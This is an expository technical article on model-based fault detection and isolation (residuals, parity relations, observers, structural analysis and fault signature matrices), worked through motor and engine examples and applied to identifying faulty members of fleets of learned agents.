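# Model-based fault detection and isolation for fleets of learned agents

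## Faults, residuals and reference models

Model-based fault detection is a control engineering method for detecting that a machine has a fault and working out which part is faulty. An engineer describes how the healthy machine behaves, usually in equations, and a computer compares that description with what the real machine does. The difference is called the residual. It stays near zero while the machine is healthy and moves away from zero when something breaks. Engineers have developed the method for systems such as aircraft, chemical plants, gas turbines and industrial robots. Diagnosis of various kinds can take up more than half of the software in the computers that manage car engines, according to *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes* (Nyberg and Frisk, 2020).

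When one member of a fleet of robots, automated vehicles or language-model agents misbehaves, the operator has to find out which one.

### The vocabulary

The standard terms come from a committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC). In IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, which Isermann and Ballé published in 1997, a fault is an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from its acceptable or usual condition. A failure is the permanent loss of the system's ability to do a required job. For example, a cracked bearing is a fault that may lead to a failure some weeks later, when the shaft seizes. Early detection is useful because it leaves time to act before the failure. A disturbance is an unknown, uncontrolled input, such as a gust of wind on an aircraft. It can change the system's outputs as much as a fault does, but it doesn't call for a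 repair.

The use of "fault" varies. Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, count external disturbances and deliberate tampering among the causes of faults. Someone who has to identify the faulty part does better to keep disturbances separate and use "fault" only for an unpermitted change in a component or an agent, whatever its cause.

Nominal behaviour is how the system behaves when nothing is wrong with it. A reference model is any description of nominal behaviour that lets one compute, or at least check, the expected signals. It may be a set of differential equations, a lookup table or a list of logical rules. A residual is a quantity, computed only from known signals, that is near zero when there is no fault.

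Sheikhi and colleagues define a residual r that depends on the fault f, the noise w, the disturbance d and the known input u. It must be zero for every d and u when there is no fault or noise, and it must not stay at zero when there is a fault. Their smallest example is a system that obeys dy/dt + y = u when healthy, where y is the measured output. The residual is r = dy/dt + y − u. The healthy system gives r = 0 for any input, so changing the input can't set off an alarm.

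Diagnosis has three tasks. Detection is finding out whether anything is wrong. Isolation is finding out what is wrong or, in a fleet, which agent is faulty. Identification, which Sheikhi and colleagues call estimation, is finding out how large the fault is and how it changes over time.

A single residual can detect several faults without isolating any of them. In a check common in production cars, the engine computer takes the manifold pressure and engine speed, uses a lookup table to estimate the air flow into the cylinders, and compares the estimate with the reading of an air-flow sensor. Nyberg and Frisk explain that a disagreement means something is wrong, but the fault could be in the pressure, speed or air-flow sensor, or it could be a leak between the air-flow sensor and the cylinder.

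### Redundancy

Computing a residual requires two ways of obtaining the same quantity. Chow, Lou and colleagues wrote in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (1984) that every failure detection method relies on redundancy, meaning relations among the measured variables.

The simplest way to get a second measurement of a quantity is to add a second sensor. If their readings differ, one of the sensors is faulty, though it may be hard to tell which. A third sensor allows a majority vote to identify the faulty one, and triple sensors are common in safety-critical equipment. However, extra sensors cost money, take up space and add weight, and some parts of the system, such as the plant itself, have no duplicates to compare.

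Analytical redundancy replaces a spare sensor with a calculation. Nyberg and Frisk say it exists when one can determine a variable x from the observations z in two ways, x = f₁(z) and x = f₂(z), and the two expressions are equal only because the model holds, not by algebra alone. They still see a need for duplicate hardware in some places, such as the inner control loop of an aircraft, where the system must detect a bad sensor and switch to another immediately.

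Whether a second route exists is a matter of counting. Take a device with output y = θu, where θ is constant but unknown. One sample, say u = 2 and y = 6, gives one equation in one unknown. It yields θ = 3, and there is nothing left over to check. A second sample brings a second equation and no new unknown, so at u = 5 the output ought to be 15. Eliminating θ leaves the residual

r = y(t₂)u(t₁) − y(t₁)u(t₂),

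which is 15·2 − 6·5 = 0 for the healthy device and 4 if the second output comes out as 17. A residual exists only where there are more independent relations than unknowns. The word "independent" matters, because writing the same equation down twice adds a line and no information.

In *Structural methods for analysis and design of large-scale diagnosis systems*, Frisk and Krysander (2015) count equations and unknowns to analyze models too large to handle by hand. They take the part of a model that has more equations than unknowns and call the surplus its degree of redundancy. Their model of a Scania truck engine has 532 equations in 528 unknowns, a surplus of only four, but it contains 1436 minimal sets of equations from which one could try to build a residual. They add that such counts give only best-case results because they ignore the numerical values in the equations.

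An older approach monitors the raw signals and needs no second route. The simplest version is limit checking, which raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range. A more elaborate version trains a classifier on recordings of healthy and faulty operation, and works best for faults that have already been recorded. Both tend to miss a signal that looks ordinary in itself but is wrong for the input that produced it. Nyberg and Frisk simulate such a case, in which an actuator fault sets in at 7 seconds, grows until 12 seconds and then vanishes. The faulty run is hard to tell from the healthy one in the plots of input and output, but the residual is zero in the healthy run and clearly leaves zero when the fault sets in.

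### Three agents and one reference model

A small example, adapted from one of Frisk and Krysander's, carries most of what follows. Three agents report the same quantity x; they could be three vehicles measuring the distance to one obstacle. A reference model g predicts x from a known input u. That makes four relations:

x = g(u), y₁ = x, y₂ = x, y₃ = x.

The reports y₁, y₂ and y₃ are known, as is u, and only x is unknown. Any two of the four relations are enough to eliminate x, and there are six such pairs, so there are six residuals. Suppose that g(u) = 10 and the agents report 10, 10 and 13.

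| Residual | Compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ = y₁ − g(u) | agent 1 with the model | 0 |
| r₂ = y₂ − g(u) | agent 2 with the model | 0 |
| r₃ = y₂ − y₁ | agent 2 with agent 1 | 0 |
| r₄ = y₃ − g(u) | agent 3 with the model | 3 |
| r₅ = y₃ − y₁ | agent 3 with agent 1 | 3 |
| r₆ = y₃ − y₂ | agent 3 with agent 2 | 3 |

The three residuals that contain agent 3 are non-zero, and the other three are zero. Any one non-zero residual would have been enough to detect the fault. The pattern of zero and non-zero residuals isolates the fault to agent 3, and the size of the non-zero ones shows that agent 3's reading is 3 too high. A signature matrix will later set out the pattern in full.

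Only three of the six residuals are independent, because four relations with one unknown give a degree of redundancy of three. The other three, r₃, r₅ and r₆, can be computed from r₁, r₂ and r₄ by subtraction (for example, r₆ = r₄ − r₂). They are still useful because they do not contain g, so a bad reference model does not affect them.

### Where the method comes from

The first research reports on model-based diagnosis appeared in the early 1970s, with chemical plants and aerospace among the earliest applications. Alan Willsky of MIT reviewed the work in *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975), which covers statistical tests on filters' prediction errors and filters built to be sensitive to particular failures. Flight tests on the F-8, a fly-by-wire aircraft, were an early success, and in 1984 Chow and colleagues still called them by far the most successful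 application.

Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, split failure detection into two stages, residual generation and decision making, and argued that making the first stage robust can make the whole system robust. Their parity relations, equations in known signals that hold as long as nothing has failed, became one standard way of generating residuals. Gertler and Staroswiecki (2002), in *Structured Fault Diagnosis in Mildly Nonlinear Systems*, trace related lines of work. Paul Frank and coworkers developed diagnostic observers, which run a model alongside the plant and correct it with the measurements. Janos Gertler, with others, extended parity relations to structured residuals, where each residual reacts to some faults and ignores the rest. Gertler and Staroswiecki write that a single residual may be enough to detect any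 fault, but that isolating a fault requires a set of residuals.

Researchers in artificial intelligence developed a similar approach using logic. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts with a description of how each component behaves when it is normal, and an observation that contradicts the assumption that they all are. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose abnormality would remove the contradiction. Reiter's example is an adding circuit of five logic gates in which both outputs are wrong. It has three possible diagnoses, one consisting of a single gate and the other two of a pair of gates. Finding them requires no statistics about which gates tend to break.

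The AI and control communities worked on diagnosis in parallel for years, as Cordier, Dague and colleagues (2004) describe in *Conflicts versus Analytical Redundancy Relations*. Reiter's approach derives diagnoses from conflicts, which are sets of components that cannot all be normal given the observations. Travé-Massuyès and Escobet (2019) point out in *BRIDGE* that a violated redundancy relation plays the same role in the control tradition, and that under stated assumptions both approaches reach the same diagnoses.

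Reiter's method gives a second possible diagnosis for the three agents, which the table hides. The non-zero residuals give three conflicts: agent 3 and the model, agent 3 and agent 1, and agent 3 and agent 2. A diagnosis has to include at least one member of each. Agent 3 alone meets this condition, but so does the set containing the model, agent 1 and agent 2. The second diagnosis would mean that x really is 13 and that the model and the other two agents are all wrong by the same amount. That is very unlikely for three unrelated instruments, but less so for agents that are copies of one another, where common-mode faults are possible.

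### Learned agents and fleets

A learned agent is a system that acts over many steps and whose behaviour comes from training, not from written rules. Examples include a robot that has learned to grasp parts, an automated vehicle with a trained driving policy and, most recently, agents built on large language models. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes agents of this newest kind as software that plans, calls tools, keeps state and coordinates with other agents. It notes that their behaviour depends on the model, the code that orchestrates them and networked services. An agent can therefore be faulty even when nothing is wrong with its neural network. The paper reports a benchmark built on that premise, with ten types of injected fault, including failed tools, corrupted tool output and work sent to the wrong agent.

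A fleet is many deployed agents under one operator, often copies of one model. Diagnosis depends greatly on whether the agents interact. Independent copies do separate jobs, like delivery robots on different streets. A fault in one doesn't affect the others' behaviour, so they can serve as a reference for it. In an interacting team, the agents pass work or signals to one another, so one agent's fault can show up in another. Suppose that agent 2 no longer measures x but passes on agent 3's report. The reports are now 10, 13 and 13. The residual between agents 2 and 3 drops to zero, and both reports differ from agent 1's and from the model. The residuals therefore point to two faulty agents when there is only one.

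*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, annotated with the help of AI tools, and finds that faults tend to enter early, often before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. The point where a team visibly goes wrong is therefore a poor guide to where the fault is. In most of the runs, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the episode, but no agent used it.

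All of this assumes that somebody can supply g. Engineers can do this for a car engine, though it is laborious. The physics of the air flow is complicated, so they fill in a table with only two inputs, pressure and speed. Nobody can write down the equations of a learned agent's correct behaviour. The input may be a paragraph of instructions or a street full of traffic, and many different responses to it may be acceptable. The benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail* avoids this problem by pairing faulty runs with fault-free runs on the same input, but an operator in the field seldom has a matching fault-free run.

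An approximate model can still serve as a reference, but Nyberg and Frisk regard model accuracy as usually the main limit on a diagnosis system. Chow and colleagues identified the reason, which is that a signal that brings out faults will also bring out any model error that resembles one. Suppose g(u) is 11 instead of 10 and the agents still report 10, 10 and 13. Five of the six residuals are now non-zero, and the reports from healthy agents 1 and 2 both differ from the model's output. Ignoring residuals smaller than 1.5 in magnitude restores the old pattern, which points to agent 3, but it would also hide an agent that read 1 too high.

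## Computing residuals from a reference model

For the three agents, a residual came from eliminating one unknown, x. Most machines are harder because their present behaviour depends on their past. A motor's speed now depends on its speed a moment ago, and perhaps on quantities that no sensor measures. Engineers call the quantities that a system carries over from one moment to the next its state. Computing a residual requires eliminating the state, and usually some disturbances, without knowing their values.

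### Parity space

A linear model in discrete time describes how the state x changes from one sample to the next, and how the measured outputs y depend on it:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + Bu·u(t) + Bd·d(t) + Bf·f(t) + noise

y(t) = C·x(t) + Du·u(t) + Dd·d(t) + Df·f(t) + noise

The input u is known, while the disturbance d and the fault f are not. The matrices hold the numbers of the model.

One sample of y usually gives too few equations to eliminate x. A second sample adds equations but no new unknown state, because the first line of the model gives the later state in terms of the earlier one. Gustafsson (2005), in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, therefore collects a window of L samples and writes them as a single equation:

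Y = O·x + Hu·U + Hd·D + Hf·F + N

Y is a column containing all the outputs in the window, and U, D and F are the corresponding columns of inputs, disturbances and faults. Here x is the state at the start of the window. The matrix O stacks the blocks C, CA, CA² and so on, which describe how that state affects the first, second, third and later outputs. Hu, Hd and Hf describe how inputs, disturbances and faults affect the outputs at the same sample and later ones. N contains the noise.

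Since Y and U are known, one can compute Y − Hu·U. This removes the effect of the input, but x and D are still in the way. The next step is to choose a matrix W that satisfies

Wᵀ[O Hd] = 0.

Each column of W is a list of weights, one for every entry of Y. The condition means that these weights add up every column of O and Hd to zero. The contributions of x and D then cancel, whatever their values, and the residual is

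r = Wᵀ(Y − Hu·U) = Wᵀ(Hf·F + N).

We compute the residual with the first expression. The second shows that only faults and noise can make the residual nonzero. The possible choices of W make up the parity space, named after the parity checks of digital logic.

With ny sensors, Y has L·ny entries. Eliminating a state with nx components leaves L·ny − nx independent residuals if there are no disturbances. If there are also nd disturbances to cancel, the number is between L(ny − nd) − nx and L·ny − nx. A long enough window therefore always yields a residual if there are more sensors than disturbances.

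Gustafsson's example is a DC motor with two states, the angle and speed of its shaft, and a sensor for each. The sampling interval is 0.4 seconds. A window of two samples gives 2·2 − 2 = 2 residuals, and one choice of W produces

r₁ = angle(t) − angle(t−1) − 0.3297·speed(t−1) − 0.0703·u(t−1)

r₂ = speed(t) − 0.6703·speed(t−1) − 0.3297·u(t−1),

where angle and speed are sensor readings and u is the voltage. The second residual compares the speed reading with a prediction from the previous reading and the voltage. If the speed sensor starts to read 1 too high, r₂ jumps to 1 at the first bad sample. One sample later, both speed readings in the window are wrong, and the residuals settle at r₁ = −0.33 and r₂ = 0.33.

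The noise N does not cancel. In Gustafsson's simulations, residuals from a two-sample window were extremely sensitive to measurement noise, even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 221. For faults of unit size, the calculated probability of mistaking a voltage fault for a speed-sensor fault, or the reverse, was 0.5%. It rose to 5% with a cheaper speed sensor whose noise had ten times the variance. A longer window quickly reduces this probability, but it also delays the alarm because it takes longer to fill with post-fault samples.

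### Observers and Kalman filters

An observer, the model that runs alongside the plant, receives the same input as the plant and predicts its output. The residual is the prediction error. Take again the system that obeys dy/dt + y = u when it is healthy. An observer for it is

dx̂/dt = −x̂ + u + k·(y − x̂), with r = y − x̂,

where x̂ is the predicted output. The last term of the equation corrects the prediction in proportion to its error. Nobody knows exactly what state the real system started in, and the correction makes the resulting error die out faster. For an unstable system, the error would grow without it.

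Choosing the gain k involves a compromise. If the sensor begins to read too high by a constant amount f, the correction pulls x̂ towards the false reading, and the residual settles at f/(1 + k). That is half of the sensor's error if k = 1 and a tenth of it if k = 9. Rapid measurement noise still passes into the residual at nearly full size, so a high gain can hide a constant sensor fault in the noise.

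A Kalman filter has the same structure as an observer, but computes its gain from the variances of the system and sensor noise. Chen (1995), in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*, explains that the filter's prediction errors are convenient for diagnosis because, while the system is healthy, they are uncorrelated over time (white noise), with a mean of zero and a known covariance. If their mean drifts or successive errors become correlated, either the system has a fault or the model is wrong.

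### Why the linear methods are closely related

Differentiating r = y − x̂ and substituting the observer's equation gives

dr/dt + (1 + k)·r = dy/dt + y − u.

The right-hand side is the residual that Sheikhi and colleagues wrote directly for this system. The observer's residual is therefore that residual after a low-pass filter, which smooths it over a time of about 1/(1 + k). Computing the direct residual requires dy/dt, which the sensor does not measure. The observer avoids this problem because it only integrates.

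Nyberg (1997), in *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, shows that the same holds for linear systems in general. One can write any linear residual generator as a fraction. The numerator combines the known signals with their derivatives or their values at other samples, and the denominator filters the result. For the residual to be unaffected by the inputs and disturbances, the numerator has to be a parity function, which the parity-space method can also produce. The designer can choose any denominator that makes the filter stable and has a high enough order to make derivatives or future samples unnecessary.

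Gustafsson finds much the same for Kalman filters. Many combinations of a filter's prediction errors over a window are always zero. Removing them leaves L·ny − nx components, the same number as in the parity-space method, and these also lie in the parity space.

A parity-space residual depends only on the samples in its window, which makes it equivalent to the residual of a dead-beat observer, whose error vanishes after a fixed number of samples. Other observers produce filtered versions of this residual, so Chen considers them more flexible than parity relations. Nyberg rejects this restriction because a designer can add the same filter to a parity relation. Nyberg seems right about the finished residual, which would make the choice between the linear methods mostly a matter of convenience and numerical accuracy. Switching methods won't reveal a fault that has no effect on any parity function.

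Derivatives are harder to remove when the model is non-linear. In *Residual Generation for Fault Diagnosis*, Frisk (2001) takes a simple model inspired by water tanks and derives the relation 2y·dy/dt + y − cu = 0, where c is a constant. A low-pass filter can still remove the derivative here, because 2y·dy/dt is the derivative of y². It can't remove the derivative from a term such as u·dy/dt, and Frisk warns that adding a linear filter is not enough in general.

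### Cancelling unknown inputs

Suppose that something outside Gustafsson's motor pushes on the shaft. This disturbance enters the model in the same way as extra voltage. A push equivalent to d volts adds 0.0703·d to r₁ and 0.3297·d to r₂ at the next sample. The combination

r = 0.3297·r₁ − 0.0703·r₂

cancels the push, whatever its size. It still reacts to the speed sensor that reads 1 too high, settling at −0.13. But there is now one residual where there were two, and it also ignores a fault in the voltage supply, because such a fault enters the model in the same way as the push.

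According to Frisk, a system with m sensors and kd independent disturbances has m − kd independent relations, so each disturbance removes one. A longer window doesn't increase this number, because delayed or filtered versions of a relation don't count as new ones. Each fault that a residual is meant to ignore also removes one relation. In one of Frisk's examples, a jet engine has eight sensors and four actuators in use, so ignoring faults in all four actuators leaves four relations.

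Chen builds the cancellation into an observer. The model is dx/dt = A·x + B·u + E·d with y = C·x. The designer has to know the matrix E, which describes how the disturbance enters, but not the disturbance d itself. This unknown-input observer estimates the state as

x̂ = z + H·y,

where the model computes z and the sensors supply H·y. The designer chooses H so that H·C·E = E, which means that the sensors account for exactly the part of the state's motion that comes from the disturbance.

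Such an H exists only if C·E has the same rank as E, which means that each independent disturbance must have a distinct effect on the rate of change of the measurements. A second condition ensures that the remaining estimation error can die out. Because of the rank condition, the observer cannot cancel more disturbances than there are independent measurements. A residual needs at least one more measurement than there are disturbances, because if the numbers are equal, Frisk's count m − kd is zero and there is nothing left to check.

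The need to know E limits the method. An engineer can often work out where an external force enters a machine's equations, but an error in the model itself has no such known direction. Chen suggests treating model errors as disturbances with an estimated E, and tries this on a simulated jet engine, among other examples. Even so, Chen wrote in 1995 that disturbance cancelling had not been fully shown to be effective in real applications, mainly because disturbances account for only a small part of the uncertainty in most systems.

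### Structural analysis of large models

The methods above start from matrices, but a large non-linear model may be a list of hundreds of equations, and it is not obvious which to combine. Frisk and Krysander begin with a table that records only which unknowns appear in which equations. Their introductory example is an electric motor, modelled in more detail than Gustafsson's.

The unknowns are the current i, the speed ω, the net torque T, the angle θ, the angular acceleration α, the motor torque Tm and the load torque Tl. The known quantities are the voltage V, the sensor readings yi, yω and yT, and the constants R (resistance), L (inductance), Ka (motor constant), J (inertia) and b (friction). The faults are a change in resistance, fR, and errors in the three sensors, fi, fω and fT.

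| Equation | i | ω | T | θ | α | Tm | Tl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1: V = i·R·(1 + fR) + L·di/dt + Ka·i·ω | × | × | | | | | |
| e2: Tm = Ka·i² | × | | | | | × | |
| e3: J·dω/dt = T − b·ω | | × | × | | | | |
| e4: T = Tm − Tl | | | × | | | × | × |
| e5: dθ/dt = ω | | × | | × | | | |
| e6: dω/dt = α | | × | | | × | | |
| e7: yi = i + fi | × | | | | | | |
| e8: yω = ω + fω | | × | | | | | |
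| e9: yT = T + fT | | | × | | | | |

The model has nine equations and seven unknowns, so there are two more equations than needed. The Dulmage-Mendelsohn decomposition, which comes from graph theory, finds the part of the model that contains this surplus. It first pairs as many unknowns as possible, each with a different equation that can determine it. Here it can pair i with e7, ω with e8, T with e9, θ with e5, α with e6, Tm with e2 and Tl with e4, which leaves e1 and e3 unpaired.

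We next trace back from the leftover equations. Checking e1 requires i and ω, which come from e7 and e8. Checking e3 requires ω and T, which come from e8 and e9. The overdetermined part of the model is therefore e1, e3, e7, e8 and e9, with three unknowns. The other four equations only supply θ, α, Tm and Tl, and no equations are left to check those values.

A residual needs only one more equation than unknowns. A minimal structurally overdetermined (MSO) set has exactly this surplus and contains no smaller set with a surplus. To find these sets, Frisk and Krysander's algorithm removes an equation, keeps the overdetermined part of what is left, and repeats this until the surplus is one. For example, removing e1 leaves e7 as the only equation in the overdetermined part that contains i. Since e7 is now needed to determine i, it drops out too. This leaves the torque balance e3, the speed sensor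 e8 and the torque sensor e9, with two unknowns, ω and T.

To get the residual from this set, take ω = yω from e8 and T = yT from e9, as they would be without faults, and substitute them into e3:

r = J·dyω/dt + b·yω − yT.

Putting the faults back in shows what the residual reacts to. Since yω = ω + fω and yT = T + fT, and since J·dω/dt + b·ω − T = 0, the true speed and torque cancel, leaving

r = J·dfω/dt + b·fω − fT.

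The resistance and the current sensor have no effect on the residual, because the set contains neither e1 nor e7. A constant error in the torque sensor appears at full size. A constant error in the speed sensor causes a brief spike when it begins, and then appears at only b times its size. If friction is low, this lasting effect may be too small to notice. The table of crosses doesn't show this, because it records whether a fault enters a residual but not how strongly.

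This model has two other MSO sets. One consists of e1, e7 and e8 and gives the electrical residual V − R·yi − L·dyi/dt − Ka·yi·yω. The other consists of e1, e3, e7 and e9 and does not use the speed sensor. The resistance fault and the current-sensor fault enter both of these sets but not the earlier one, so no combination of the three can distinguish the two faults. Adding a second current sensor raises the number of MSO sets to six.

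Large models have more sets than anyone would want to build residuals from, so designers have to select. The 1,436 minimal sets in the Scania truck engine model are MSO sets. A model of a turbocharged petrol engine has far fewer equations (67) but 394,546 MSO sets, because its surplus is seven instead of four. Frisk and Krysander first keep only the sets that are sensitive to the smallest groups of faults, which leaves 32 for the truck engine and 159 for the petrol engine. Six of the 32 are enough to isolate any one of the truck engine's seven modelled faults. For the petrol engine, their selection algorithm picks seven sets.

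Counting can also miss a residual that exists. If two sensors both measure x₁ + x₂, there are two equations and two unknowns, so there is no surplus. Yet the readings should be equal, so their difference is a valid residual. Rewriting a model can cause the same problem. For example, replacing T with Tm − Tl throughout the motor model leaves e3, e8 and e9 with three unknowns, ω, Tm and Tl. The count then shows no surplus, although the residual works as before. Frisk and Krysander advise manipulating the equations as little as possible before the analysis.

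### Choosing a route

Engineers need the numerical values of the model's parameters to build parity relations and observers. They also need the noise variances for a Kalman filter and the matrix E for an unknown-input observer. They can find MSO sets without any of these values, while they are still deciding which sensors to install, but they need J and b to compute the motor's residual. If the parameter values are unknown, they can instead estimate W from recordings of healthy operation.

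The same set of equations can lead to very different computations. The residual from e3, e8 and e9 contains the derivative of the speed reading. If the sensor takes a reading every 0.01 seconds and each reading is off by up to 0.01, the difference between two successive readings, divided by the time between them, can be off by 2. The alternative is to integrate the torque balance,

dω̂/dt = (yT − b·ω̂)/J,

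and use r = yω − ω̂. This avoids the derivative, but if friction is low, an error in the starting speed takes a long time to fade, and a small constant error in the torque reading builds up into a large error in ω̂. Frisk and Krysander generally prefer integration, without claiming that it is always best.

The set without the speed sensor has a different problem. Solving e1 for the speed requires dividing by the current, so the result is useless whenever the current is close to zero. Integrating e3 to obtain the speed instead avoids the division. Such problems appear only when one tries to turn a set into a working computation, so one of the selection methods that Frisk and Krysander describe tries this for each candidate in turn and skips those that fail.

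A relation that involves little of the model is often the better choice. Frisk gives an example in which an input u drives two stages in series, with parameters a and b. The first stage has the output y₂ and the second has the output y₁. Predicting y₁ from u requires both parameters, while predicting it from y₂ requires only b. An error in the y₁ sensor has the same effect on both residuals. Suppose that a and b are both 1, but the model has a = 1.1, and that a constant input of 10 has brought both outputs to 10. The prediction from u is 10/1.1 = 9.1, so the first residual is 0.9 with no fault present, while the second is zero. However, faults in the y₂ sensor affect the second residual and not the first. Frisk adds that simpler relations do not always depend less on the model.

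Numerical errors can make a residual react to the wrong faults, as Frisk found with the jet engine. Its linear model has 26 states, and its slowest process is about 100,000 times slower than its fastest. Frisk wanted a residual that reacts to sensor faults and ignores actuator faults. An algorithm that looks for the simplest relations found four candidates, and the simplest gave a working residual of order four. The basic parity-space method of Chow and Willsky produced 211 candidates, many of them combinations of one another. The one Frisk tested reacted to the actuator faults at least as strongly as to the sensor faults, because rounding errors prevented the effects of the actuator faults from canceling out.

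Many bad choices show up when the residual is computed on a recording of healthy operation in which the input varies widely. If the residual is jagged even when the input is steady, it probably contains a derivative of a noisy signal. If it follows the input, a parameter is probably wrong, and if it drifts slowly, an integration is accumulating errors. Such a recording may not reveal a failed cancellation like the one in the jet engine. Finding one requires injecting the faults that the residual should ignore, at least in simulation.

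## Arranging residuals so that each fault leaves its own pattern

One residual above its threshold shows that something is wrong. To identify the fault, an engineer needs several residuals that react to different faults, and a record of which faults each one reacts to.

### The signature matrix

The fault can be in the reference model g or in any one of the three agents, which gives four cases. A residual reacts to a fault if it contains the faulty quantity, so the fault signature matrix follows from the definitions of the six residuals. In the matrix, a 1 means that the residual reacts to the fault and a 0 means that it does not.

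| Residual | Reference | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ = y₁ − g(u) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r₂ = y₂ − g(u) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r₃ = y₂ − y₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r₄ = y₃ − g(u) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| r₅ = y₃ − y₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r₆ = y₃ − y₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When g(u) was 10 and the agents reported 10, 10 and 13, the last three residuals were non-zero. Read from top to bottom, this gives the pattern 000111, which matches only the column for agent 3. If all three agents had reported 10 while the reference predicted 13, the pattern would have been 110100, which matches the column for the reference.

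Cao and Gertler use the same matrix in *Partial PCA-Based Optimal Structured Residual Design for Fault Isolation* for a system with one input and three outputs, where the measured input replaces the reference. Each fault that a residual ignores uses up one of the three independent relations, so a residual can ignore at most two faults, and each of the six rows already ignores two.

Gertler and Staroswiecki show that a residual can ignore a chosen group of faults and still react to another fault only if that fault's effect is not a combination of the ignored effects. This is why the residual that cancelled the push on the motor's shaft also ignored a voltage fault.

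### One fault each, or all but one

The easiest matrix to read has one residual for each fault, which responds only to that fault. If the reference g is assumed to be fault-free, r₁, r₂ and r₄ already have this form, because each compares a different agent with g. If g can also be faulty, there are four faults, and each residual would have to be unaffected by three of them, which is impossible with three independent relations.

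*Double Fault Distinguishability in Linear Systems* (Kościelny and Łabęda-Grudziak, 2013) gives a general limit of one fault per measured output. Every output has a sensor that can fail, so the sensor faults alone reach the limit. Actuators and other components can also fail, so Kościelny and Łabęda-Grudziak consider the design useless in industrial practice.

The other standard design requires much less, only that each residual ignore one fault and react to all the others. For the three agents, four such residuals are easy to write down. The last two columns give their values for two sets of reports, with g(u) = 10 in both.

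| Residual | Reference | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Reports 10, 10, 13 | Reports 10, 12, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ + y₂ − 2y₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −6 | −6 |
| y₂ + y₃ − 2g(u) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| y₁ + y₃ − 2g(u) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| y₁ + y₂ − 2g(u) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the first set of reports, the only residual at zero is the one that leaves out agent 3, so agent 3 is faulty. In the second set, agents 2 and 3 are both wrong, and all four residuals are non-zero. Any other pair of faults would normally give the same result, so the design detects a double fault but can't identify the pair.

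The one-fault-only design handles this case easily. With a trusted reference, r₁ is 0, r₂ is 2 and r₄ is 4, which points to agents 2 and 3. The six pairwise residuals also identify these agents, without needing a trusted reference. Only r₁ is zero, and agents 2 and 3 are the only pair that does not affect it. The pairwise method works here because the two errors differ. If both agents had reported 14, r₆ would also be zero, and faults in both the reference and agent 1 would explain the pattern equally well.

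The number of zeros also affects how clearly a fault stands out from noise. Cao and Gertler compared the pairwise matrix with the all-but-one matrix on two small systems. They scaled the weights in each residual so that their squares added up to one, which gives all the residuals the same noise if the measurements are equally noisy. They then compared the weakest responses to a fault of size 1. In a system whose outputs were 1.5, 7.5 and 6 times the input, the weakest response was 0.13 for the pairwise residuals and 0.23 for the all-but-one residuals. With outputs of 1.5, 1.6 and 1 times the input, the pairwise residuals had the higher value, 0.53 compared with 0.47.

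Pairwise residuals work badly for the first system because comparing the input with the second output means multiplying the input, and any noise in it, by 7.5. An error of 1 in the output is small by comparison. The three agents don't have this problem because they all report the same quantity. With the same scaling, their pairwise residuals respond with 1/√2 = 0.71, while the weakest response in the all-but-one table is 1/√6 = 0.41.

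### Reshaping the motor's residuals

Residuals often don't have a useful pattern at first, but an engineer may be able to combine them into new residuals that do. In Gustafsson's DC motor, a voltage fault of size 1 changed r₁ and r₂ by 0.0703 and 0.3297, and a speed sensor that read 1 too high eventually changed them by −0.3297 and 0.3297. Both faults affect both residuals, so the signature matrix has two identical columns.

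The sizes of the effects are different, however, and that is enough to separate the faults. Write the effects as the columns of a matrix, with the voltage fault first:

F = [ 0.0703  −0.3297 ]
  [ 0.3297   0.3297 ]

We want a matrix T that turns these columns into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so T·F has to be the identity matrix and T is the inverse of F. The determinant of F is 0.0703·0.3297 + 0.3297·0.3297 = 0.1319. Swapping the two diagonal entries, changing the signs of the other two and dividing by the determinant gives

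T = [  2.5  2.5  ]
  [ −2.5  0.533 ]

The new residuals are therefore s₁ = 2.5·r₁ + 2.5·r₂ and s₂ = −2.5·r₁ + 0.533·r₂. Each fault should now move only one of them:

| Fault of size 1 | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 2.5·0.0703 + 2.5·0.3297 = 1 | −2.5·0.0703 + 0.533·0.3297 = 0 |
| Speed sensor | −2.5·0.3297 + 2.5·0.3297 = 0 | 2.5·0.3297 + 0.533·0.3297 = 1 |

Substituting the formulas for r₁ and r₂ shows why this works:

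s₁ = 2.5·[angle(t) − angle(t−1) + speed(t) − speed(t−1)] − u(t−1)

s₂ = 0.533·speed(t) + 0.467·speed(t−1) − 2.5·[angle(t) − angle(t−1)]

The speed readings enter s₁ only through their difference, so a constant error in them cancels. The residual s₂ doesn't use the voltage; it compares the measured speed with the speed implied by the change in angle over 0.4 seconds. Apart from a scale factor, it is the same residual that cancelled the push on the shaft. With only two faults, the two standard designs are the same, since reacting to all faults but one means reacting to the other.

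The pattern takes one sample to settle. When the speed sensor first goes wrong, speed(t) contains the error but speed(t−1) doesn't, so s₁ jumps to 2.5 and s₂ only to 0.533. For that one sample, the fault looks more like a voltage fault. Gustafsson notes that designing each residual separately, so that it cancels the other faults at every sample, avoids this. This requires at least as many sensors as there are faults and disturbances together. The motor has just enough, but the residual that leaves out the speed sensor would have to use angle readings alone, and would need three of them.

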